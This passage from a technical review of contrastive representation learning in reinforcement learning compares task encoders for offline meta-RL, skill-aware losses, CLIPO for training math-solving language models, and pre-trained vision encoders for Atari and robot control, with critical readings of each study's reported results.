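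A further experiment weakens the case for the special negatives. When Yuan and Lu kept the transition encoder but used ordinary transitions from other tasks as negatives, the cheetah scored −98 with unfamiliar data, close to CORRO's −90. FOCAL scored −208 even with an InfoNCE loss. Most of the improvement therefore came from encoding one transition at a time. This may be because evidence about the policy builds up over a trajectory, as in the sum above, while a single action reveals little. CORRO's results on the hopper also used ordinary negatives.

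Poor negatives can also make the method fail. In the point-robot task, the recorded policies headed in different directions and rarely visited the same states, so the generative model reproduced the outcome from the anchor's own task and the negatives were effectively positives. The contrastive loss stayed at 2.83, the value for random guessing among 17 candidates, and the agent scored −9.4, about as badly as a random policy. Adding noise to the rewards allowed the agent to solve the task.

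Data from random exploration did far less harm than data from a policy trained for another task. With a random explorer, FOCAL scored −42 on the cheetah and CORRO scored −43. Random movement doesn't match any particular task's policy, and it probably resembled some of the training recordings, which include each policy's early, unskilled behavior.

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues remove information about the recorded policy from the task embedding $z$ more directly. They train a generator to imitate the recorded actions from the state and $z$, and train the encoder to make the generated actions as varied as possible. If $z$ revealed how the recorded policy acts, the generator could copy it closely and its actions would vary less. They also keep a loss like FOCAL's, which conflicts with this one. With one policy per task, an embedding that identifies the task also identifies the policy, so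 the encoder cannot remove all information about the policy without also losing the task. CORRO avoids this conflict in principle, because its negatives train the encoder to capture only what the reward and next state add once the state and action are known.

### An embedding that moves while the policy learns

Even an encoder that separates tasks correctly can cause trouble by changing. In the usual set-up the encoder and the policy take turns to update, so the policy keeps having to relearn what each embedding means. Zhang and colleagues derived a lower bound on how much the return improves in one round:

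$$J_2-J_1 \ge \varepsilon - \frac{2R_{\max}L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,2|Z_2-Z^*| + |Z_2-Z_1|\,\big].$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the policy's improvement measured with an ideal embedding $Z^*$, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $L$ limits how sharply the policy responds to the embedding. The last term, which earlier analyses left out, is the distance the embedding moved during the round. At $\gamma = 0.99$ its coefficient is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}L$, so the bound shows that this movement could cause trouble but is little use for estimating how much.

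Their experiments varied the schedule, with eight seeds per setting. Updating the encoder once for every two or three policy updates helped more often than updating it two or three times per policy update, and it also saved computation. The standard one-to-one schedule didn't give the best final results, but it was compared with the best of four alternatives, which weakens the evidence against it. When Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder first and then froze it, the ant did clearly worse.

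They also found that agents whose task embeddings formed less clearly separated clusters sometimes earned more reward. Fu et al. and Yuan and Lu had both presented plots of well-separated clusters as evidence for their encoders. Such plots show that an encoder distinguishes the tasks, but not that a policy has learned to use the distinction.

### Positives from the same stage of a task

CoTA-DT, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, takes its positives from a narrower source, the same trajectory as the anchor. The anchor is a segment of about 20 steps, and the positive is a slightly earlier or later segment. Negatives come from other tasks. The policy is a decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from the remaining target return and the states and actions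 so far. It also receives the task embedding as input.

The positive comes from nearly the same moment as the anchor, so it shares the anchor's stage of the task as well as the task itself. If segments fall into ten equally common stages, an encoder that records only the stage can rule out about 90% of the negatives without recording which task it is. Zhao and colleagues want some information about the stage, because a robot that is starting to move needs different actions from one that is already running. But they acknowledge that the embedding can reflect local behaviour more than the goal, especially in poor recordings or early in an episode.

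To correct this, CoTA-DT averages the embeddings of many segments from one task and trains the average to match a written description of the task, with descriptions of other tasks as negatives. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one stage. Two more losses train the embedding to help predict the next state, the reward and the return. In a new task, the agent starts with an embedding derived from the description and replaces it with one computed from its own transitions once it has collected enough.

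On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, CoTA-DT scored 1,293 on new tasks without any recordings from them, compared with 1,104 for the best competing method. Its score fell to 1,019 without the contrastive loss on segments, and to 868 without the match with descriptions. The last comparison is a little unfair, since the agent also relies on that match for its starting embedding.

These scores measure something different from CORRO's. The descriptions give the agent a lot of information, including the goal's coordinates in the point-robot task. Episodes in that task last only 20 steps, so the agent never replaces the embedding it derived from the text. Each task's recordings also came from policies trained for that task, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the encoder on data from unfamiliar policies. The written description may keep the agent from confusing policy with task at the start,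 but it is unclear whether the later embeddings separate the two.

### Skills in place of tasks

All these methods are designed to distinguish every task from every other, even when two tasks call for the same behaviour. In *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Dunion and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot arm that has to move a cube across a table. If friction is high, the arm should lift the cube, whatever the exact level of friction. If the cube is too heavy to lift, the arm should push it.

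They define a skill as the policy with its task embedding held fixed, and aim for embeddings that distinguish skills. Writing $\pi_z$ for the skill that goes with embedding $z$, and $\tau$ for a trajectory from that skill, they maximise

$$I(z;\tau) - I(z;\tau\,|\,\pi_z).$$

The subtraction removes any information in the embedding about the trajectory beyond the skill. In practice, the positives are the current task's highest-return trajectories, and the negatives are its lowest-return ones. On a high-friction table, for example, training pulls the embeddings of successful lifts together and moves them away from those of failed pushes.

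Yu and colleagues added this loss to CCM and to TESAC, an agent with a task encoder but no contrastive loss. They trained the agents with a range of masses and frictions, then tested them on values moderately or far outside that range. The table shows success rates over five seeds.

| Agent | Training | Moderate change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESAC | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CCM | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
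| TESAC + skill loss | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| CCM + skill loss | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The last two rows are nearly equal, so training the encoder to tell tasks apart, which only the last row does, added almost nothing once the encoder separated good behaviour from bad. Yu and colleagues found the improvements statistically significant, but the standard deviations in the extreme test are about as large as the averages. In their tests on simulated walking robots, under extreme changes, the skill loss raised CCM's return from 1,527 to 2,007 on an ant with disabled legs, which has to find new ways of moving, but made no difference on a hopper, which only has to hop.

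The loss never compares two tasks. If two high-friction tables end up with similar embeddings, that is because successful lifts look alike on both and the network generalises. The embedding is also designed to encode behaviour, which CORRO tries to prevent. This is not a problem for Yu and colleagues because their agent collects its own data in every task. With fixed recordings from a different policy for each task, the same embedding might again mostly identify the policy that produced the recording.

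### Correct and failed solutions in language models

*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar contrast between success and failure to language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at each problem, 16 by default, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. A right answer reached by luck through faulty reasoning therefore gets the same reward as one reached through sound reasoning. Cui and colleagues assume that sound solutions share a structure while errors vary, so resemblance to other correct attempts should indicate good reasoning.

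CLIPO averages the model's internal vectors over an attempt and passes the result through a small trainable layer to get an embedding. For each correct attempt, another correct one is the positive and the rest of the group are negatives. The contrastive loss trains the small layer and also changes the reward of a correct attempt $i$:

$$r_i' = 1 + \max(-0.2\,\mathcal{L}_i,\,-0.5).$$

A correct attempt scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on how closely its embedding matches the positive and how much it differs from the others. Groups with fewer than two correct attempts, or with no failures, get no adjustment.

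GRPO, the standard training algorithm here, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every correct attempt's reward fell by the same amount, this step would cancel the reduction exactly. CLIPO therefore changes GRPO's training only by favouring some correct attempts over others. This helps if the outliers among the correct attempts are lucky guesses. But a sound but unusual proof can also be an outlier, and if most correct attempts share a faulty shortcut, the adjustment favours the shortcut.

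The loss also treats the other correct attempts as negatives, so it contains false negatives by design. Two alternative losses that treat all correct attempts as positives still improved on GRPO by only about 0.5 points on average, compared with 1.1 for this loss.

The evidence on generalisation is positive but modest. Cui and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems. Adding CLIPO to GRPO raised accuracy from 87.8% to 88.0% on new GSM8K problems and from 50.8% to 54.2% on the hardest altered version of the problems. Some of the difference between these gains is because the easier test left less room to improve. With DAPO, a stronger base algorithm, the gain on the altered problems was 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 for GRPO. Across eight benchmarks and four base algorithms, the average gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points.

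A 7-billion-parameter model trained on harder mathematics gained 0.8 to 1.4 points on average. It improved with all four algorithms on slightly altered problems, but with only two on heavily altered ones. When Cui and colleagues froze the small layer at its initial values, roughly 70% of the average gain over GRPO disappeared in both experiments, so most of the benefit depended on learning which attempts were alike. But the positives always solve the same problem, so CLIPO never trains the model to recognise that two different problems need the same argument.

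## Pre-training on many games and robot tasks, and how far it transfers

Several tasks can share one encoder without a rule for matching their states. In pre-training, researchers train an encoder on recordings from many games or robots, then train a new policy on top of it for each new task, often with the encoder frozen. How much this helps should depend on the objective and on how far the new task differs from the recordings. Most comparisons can't isolate the effect of the objective because the encoders also differ in training data and network. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by training the same network on the same data with each of twelve objectives.

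### Fifty Atari games

Their Atari Pre-training Benchmark uses a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and 10 million transitions from 50 games. The transitions come from the first fifth of the training of DQN, a basic Q-learning agent, so they include both clumsy and competent play. After pre-training, Kim and colleagues froze the encoder and trained new upper layers for each test game. One regime trained these layers to imitate 50,000 frames of expert play, and the other trained them by RL on 50,000 steps in the game.

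The test games fall into three groups: the 50 training games, 10 new games of familiar kinds (such as Pong and Seaquest), and 5 games with new mechanics. Those 5 are an arithmetic quiz, Othello, the tile-stacking game Klax, Human Cannonball, and Surround, in which players leave trails that they must not hit. Each game gets its own policy, so the scores, like those in ATC's transfer tests, don't measure zero-shot generalisation.

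CURL matches two altered copies of an image, and ATC matches an image with a later one. R3M, a method from robotics, also has a time-contrastive loss. Kim and colleagues could not get the original R3M to train well, so their version uses ATC's loss with one extra negative, a frame from further ahead in the same trajectory. The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image's features and reconstructs the image, while SiamMAE reconstructs a later frame using an earlier one. SPR predicts future embeddings from the actions taken. It normally has no negatives, but in their study it had a contrastive loss.

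In the table, 0 is the score of random play. For the first two groups, 100 is DQN's score. For the third, 100 is the score that Rainbow, a stronger Q-learning agent, reaches after a short training run, so the third group's scores can't be compared with the others. Each figure averages the middle half of the runs, with three seeds per game.

| Objective | Training games, imitation | New, familiar kinds, imitation | New mechanics, imitation | Training games, RL | New, familiar kinds, RL | New mechanics, RL |
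|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| MAE (images) | 6 | 3 | 26 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| CURL (images) | 7 | 9 | 35 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| ATC (video) | 14 | 16 | 54 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| SiamMAE (video) | 22 | 14 | 50 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| R3M's time contrast (video) | 22 | 16 | 48 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Behavioural cloning (actions) | 21 | 23 | 44 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| SPR (actions) | 27 | 16 | 40 | 16 | 17 | 7 |
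| Inverse model (actions) | 26 | 22 | 53 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Decision transformer (reward) | 28 | 21 | 42 | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| CQL, squared error (reward) | 33 | 20 | 39 | 19 | 18 | 7 |
| CQL, distributional (reward) | 32 | 19 | 49 | 19 | 16 | 6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that task-agnostic objectives, which use only images or video, help in all three groups, while objectives that use actions or reward help mainly on games like those in the training data. Their explanation is that objects and motion matter in every game, whereas knowing which objects earn points in a shooting game helps little in an arithmetic quiz. In a few sample frames, the encoders trained on actions or reward focused on the player's ship in Space Invaders and in Assault, a shooting game not in the training data. ATC's encoder did not focus specifically on the ship.

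The imitation scores support part of this account. On the training games, image objectives averaged 6, video objectives 19, objectives that use actions 25, and those that use reward 31. On the games with new mechanics, video objectives averaged 51, action-based ones 46 and reward-based ones 43. But on new games of familiar kinds, action-based and reward-based objectives both averaged 20, and video objectives averaged 16. Kim and colleagues write that the reward-based objectives fell behind video on these games too, but in their imitation results all three reward-based objectives beat all three video ones.

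The RL results are even less clear. On the games with new mechanics, all four averages are between 9 and 10, so the type of data made no visible difference. Every objective beat the untrained encoder in all six columns. The task-specific objectives therefore lost some of their advantage on unfamiliar games but still helped.

The ranking is also based on only five games. ATC's imitation score averages the middle half of the runs, which excludes Othello, where even the untrained encoder beat the reference agent, and Klax, where no objective reached 4% of the reference score. ATC leads on the remaining three games because of Human Cannonball, where it scored 39 and the next best objective scored 16. Four other objectives, including one based on reward, did better than ATC on the arithmetic quiz and Surround combined.

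The inverse model, which predicts the action taken between two frames, fits the explanation poorly. It counts as task-specific, yet on the games with new mechanics it came first in RL and almost tied for first in imitation. Perhaps the useful distinction is whether an objective depends on a game's scoring. Features that capture what an action changes on the screen may transfer well even when the new game rewards something else.

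Kim and colleagues also changed only the mode of 21 training games, which alters details such as colours and shapes, and found much the same pattern as on the original games. Pre-training on more expert data helped on the training games, but it helped less on new games than pre-training on a mixture of good and bad play. They suspect this is because skilled play is repetitive and gives the encoder too little variety.

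### One encoder, but no matched states

The contrastive objectives behind these results do not train the encoder to recognize which states correspond across games. In CURL, ATC and R3M's loss, the anchor and positive always come from the same game, and states from other games serve only as negatives. For example, a state in Space Invaders where an enemy is about to hit the player never forms a positive pair with a similar state in Phoenix, and the loss pushes the two apart whenever both appear in the same batch.

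The game is a context variable, like the walls in Sokoban. If a batch of 512 mixes the 50 games evenly, an anchor has about 10 negatives from its own game and 501 from others. An encoder that only recognised the game could lower the loss from $\ln 512 = 6.24$ to about $\ln 11 = 2.40$ without encoding anything that happens during play. Some layers above the encoder are also specific to each game, so even objectives that predict actions don't require the encoder to represent "dodge left" the same way in every game.

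R3M's extra negative comes from the anchor's own trajectory, so the encoder can't rule it out just by recognising the game. Adding it to ATC raised the score on the training games from 14 to 22 in imitation and from 7 to 12 in RL. It made little difference on new games of familiar kinds. On games with new mechanics, it lowered the imitation score from 54 to 48 but raised the RL score from 8 to 11. The extra negative evidently helped the encoder represent the games it was trained on, as expected from the Sokoban results, but most of the gain didn't transfer to new games.

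Pre-training is therefore more likely to transfer general visual features, such as detectors for small moving objects, than a correspondence between states. The new upper layers have to learn what the objects mean in each game. General features also explain why the encoder can be useful in a game that has no counterpart in the training data.

### R3M and human video

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to robots by training an encoder on Ego4D, over 3,500 hours of first-person video of activities such as cooking and assembling things. The time-contrastive loss takes three frames from a clip and pulls the first closer to the second than to the third, or to a frame from another clip. A second contrastive loss trains a network to predict from two frames whether a written description, such as "putting the apple on the plate", has been carried out. A penalty on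 the size of the embeddings encourages the encoder to leave out irrelevant detail.

Policies that used R3M's frozen encoder and imitated a small number of demonstrations succeeded 62% of the time on 12 simulated robot tasks, over 10 percentage points more than with CLIP or MoCo. To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, Nair and colleagues trained MoCo, which like CURL matches two views of one image, on the same video frames. It scored 42% on a set of kitchen tasks, while R3M scored 53%. Time contrast explains only part of R3M's advantage, because removing the language loss lowered its average over the 12 tasks from 62% to 53%, the largest drop from any single change. The Atari version of R3M has no language loss, so its scores don't include the benefit of the component that helped most on the robot tasks.

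### Instructions as goals

*PRTS* (2026) adds contrastive goal-reaching to the pre-training of a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It uses the instruction as the goal, whereas ordinary contrastive goal-reaching uses a state that the same trajectory reaches later. The instruction stays the same throughout the trajectory, so picking the goal by drawing a random delay no longer works.

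The training replaces the random delay with weights. Suppose an instruction is the anchor and $S$ is the set of all state-action pairs in the batch that belong to its task. If pair $j$ comes from step $t_j$ of a demonstration that lasts $T_j$ steps, its share of the target is

$$q_j = \frac{\gamma^{T_j-t_j}}{\sum_{i\in S}\gamma^{T_i-t_i}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.995$, as in the experiments, a pair 10 steps from the end and one 200 steps from the end would get shares of 72% and 28%. At the optimum, the inner product of the two embeddings is

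$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(l) = (T-t)\log\gamma + C(l),$$

where $l$ is the instruction and $C(l)$ doesn't depend on the state or action. The score is thus the logarithm of the discounted chance of completing the task, up to a constant, if every demonstration succeeds. A second loss makes each state-action pair the anchor and trains the model to pick out its instruction from those of other tasks.

This changes which states the loss links. If two demonstrations of the same instruction take place in different kitchens, their states are positives for the same anchor, and states equally far from completion should get the same score. VEP similarly matched states by their distance from a reward. In PRTS, however, only the scores have to agree, and the network is also trained to predict the demonstrated actions, which encourages it to represent states differently when they need different movements.

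To measure the effect of the contrastive losses, the researchers pre-trained an otherwise identical model without them. They then trained both models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, where the contrastive model succeeded 98.4% of the time and the other 97.8%. These scores leave almost no room for improvement. LIBERO-Pro is much harder because it changes the tasks to expose policies that have memorised their training scenes. Its position test swaps the locations of the object to pick up and the place to put it. Its task test keeps the scene but changes the target named in the instruction. The table shows success rates on variants of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, without further training.

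| LIBERO group | New positions, without contrast | New positions, with contrast | New tasks, without contrast | New tasks, with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.8 | 26.8 | 34.4 | 62.2 |
| Object | 4.8 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Goal | 13.0 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 33.8 |
| Long | 10.4 | 15.4 | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Average | 13.8 | 24.3 | 20.1 | 31.5 |

The contrastive losses raised the average success rate by 10.5 percentage points for new positions and 11.4 for new tasks. The Object group accounted for about three quarters of the gain for positions, and the Spatial group for about 60% of the gain for tasks. Even with the losses, the robot failed more than two thirds of the time in both settings. The losses made little difference when the changes were milder. Both versions succeeded 97% of the time with reworded instructions, and the version without the losses did slightly better with objects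 of a different look or size, at 84.5% to 82.3%.

The ablation also shows that the contrastive losses account for only part of the model's lead over its rivals. On new tasks, the full model scored 31.5%, the version without contrastive losses 20.1%, and π0.5, a leading robot model, 0.8%. On real robots, the full model had a 73.8% success rate on instructions that recombined familiar skills, compared with 35% for π0.5. That test did not include the version without contrastive losses.

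The researchers also plotted the score over a recorded demonstration of packing shoes, a task absent from the pre-training data. The score rose from 0.28 to 0.57 as the robot progressed, but stayed at or below 0.20 when they substituted an instruction about soy sauce and a paper cup. The rise suggests that the score tracks progress. The gap between the two instructions is weaker evidence, because the scene contained no soy sauce or paper cup, so a model that only recognised objects could have told the instructions apart.

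### Which encoders lead now

R3M now performs well below newer encoders. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared nine frozen encoders on a real two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. They trained a new policy on each encoder for six tasks, such as folding shorts and pouring, with 12 trials per task.

| Encoder | What its training does | Average success |
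|---|---|---|
| R3M | Orders frames in time and matches them to language | 17% |
| VideoMAE | Fills in masked video | 26% |
| VC-1 | Fills in masked images | 27% |
| Qwen3.5's vision encoder | Serves a general vision-language model | 34% |
| MVP | Fills in masked images | 42% |
| DINOv2 | Matches views of an image, without negatives | 42% |
| SigLIP | Matches images to captions, with negatives | 42% |
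| SigLIP 2 | Extends SigLIP's training | 43% |
| CAIP | Matches images to hand movements, with negatives | 76% |

The CAIP encoder takes an image and an instruction as the anchor and roughly the next two seconds of hand movement as the positive. It therefore treats two scenes as alike if similar movements tend to follow, even if one is a kitchen and the other a workshop. This is similar to how policy similarity embeddings match states by behaviour, but the behaviour comes from 32,041 hours of video of people at work and 88 hours of robot data, and nobody has to solve each task first.

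The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of this objective from that of the data. CAIP started from SigLIP 2's weights, so its gain over SigLIP 2 comes from the extra training, but that training also added a large amount of relevant video. When Sharma and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the movements directly instead of matching them, it learned nothing useful, which suggests that the contrastive loss matters too. R3M's last place may partly reflect its age, since its largest released network is a ResNet-50.

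CAIP also has the false-negative problem. If two people in the same batch are pouring water, the loss pushes each image away from the other's nearly identical movement. Sharma and colleagues suggest giving such negatives less weight, as the loss for policy similarity embeddings does. The features are also sensitive to changes in the scene. On three of the tasks, CAIP's average fell from 81% to 51% with an added lamp, to 43% in dim light and to 53% with two extra objects on the table. It still did better than the two other encoders in that test, and MVP fell from 52% to 6% with the lamp.

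Which general vision model works best depends on the test. *Patch Policy* (2026) found DINOv2 and WebSSL, which both learn from images without captions, the most effective of five encoders for robot tasks, ahead of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos. SigLIP 2 did poorly there, perhaps because matching captions sacrifices geometric detail that robots need. But in *JEPA-VLA* (2026), adding V-JEPA 2 to a robot model raised success on LIBERO's long tasks from 25.8% to 41.0%, compared with 33.6% for SigLIP and at most 31.2% for DINOv2. V-JEPA 2 also beat VC-1 on most tasks in a broader set. On DMControl, *Exploring Conditions for Diffusion models in Robotic Control* (2025) reports an average of 60.8 for SigLIP and 52.5 for DINOv2, though each was far behind on some tasks.

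So contrastive training is not consistently better or worse than the alternatives. Image-caption contrast performs about as well as DINOv2, predictive video models lead in some tests, and a contrastive encoder that uses actions as positives has the largest margin. Sharma and colleagues did not test V-JEPA 2 or WebSSL, so it is unclear how much of that margin would remain against them.

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) proposes a less demanding way to choose an encoder, which is to measure how well the state of the environment can be predicted from its features. Across many encoders and environments, this accuracy correlates strongly with the success of policies built on the encoders. The correlation helps rank candidates but doesn't guarantee that a particular encoder will work well. For example, Arnold and Sha's frozen encoder recorded the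 distance to the obstacle accurately but still led to a weak agent.
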